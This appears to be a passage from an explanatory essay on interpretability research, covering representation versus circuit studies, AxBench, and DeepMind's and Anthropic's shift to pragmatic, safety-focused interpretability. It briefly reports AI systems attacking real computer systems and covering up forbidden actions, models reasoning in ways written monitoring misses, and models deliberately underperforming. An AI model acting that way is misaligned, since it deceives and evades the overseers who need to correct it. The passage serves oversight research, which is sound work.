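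The practical version of the argument for studying representations is better. If many components each contribute a little, a complete circuit may exist but be too large for anyone to understand. A study of representations can then describe something useful without listing every component. Zou and colleagues still include operations in their approach, which centres on "representations and transformations between them".

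AxBench gives mixed support to Zou and colleagues' approach. Their method for finding directions scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, well below the scores for the simple difference between averages. However, AxBench paired its examples at random and did not use the carefully designed prompts that Zou and colleagues recommend. The success of plain probes is better evidence that researchers can do useful work at the level of representations.

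In a broader argument, Hiscott and Hendrycks, who also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, compare AI models to the weather, which forecasters do not predict by following individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. They also consider the record poor. One study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla took months to find the components involved in a single task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

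These are good reasons to doubt that researchers will soon reverse-engineer a whole model, but they are weaker objections to explaining one behaviour, which does not require compressing everything the model can do. Probes also simplify drastically, and the Gemini results show that they miss unusual cases too. The weather analogy supports describing models at a higher level, but forecasters still need equations for how pressure and temperature change. Similarly, a researcher who works with representations instead of neurons may still need to know how one representation leads to another.

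### How laboratories divide their effort

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries simple methods such as prompting and probing before complicated ones. Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity in autoencoders, and learned less from this than from testing autoencoders on tasks. They had already made autoencoders a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. Nanda had described a similar aim in a July 2025 interview. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised it as the view that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should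 help if other methods fill in the gaps.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change, arguing that major discoveries often come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers keep only the methods that beat a baseline on some task, they may discard the ones that produce understanding. The team answers that a task can itself test understanding, as the hidden-goal exercise does. This answers part of the objection, but it does not address basic research whose value would take longer than a project to appear.

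Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Its priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

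Lindsey gives several reasons for the shift, including that models are becoming harder to monitor through what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who rely on reading written reasoning may therefore miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers increasingly have to explain incidents to the public. Developers need readable signals to monitor unwritten reasoning, and they also need evidence about what caused a decision when they explain an incident.

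Research on circuits also continues, and *Reverse engineering*, part of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in that area. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI oversight, plans to use both kinds of evidence as training data. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one model to predict the results of experiments on another, including patching, steering and probing its activations. A person could then ask when a model deliberately underperforms, and check the answer by running the corresponding experiment.
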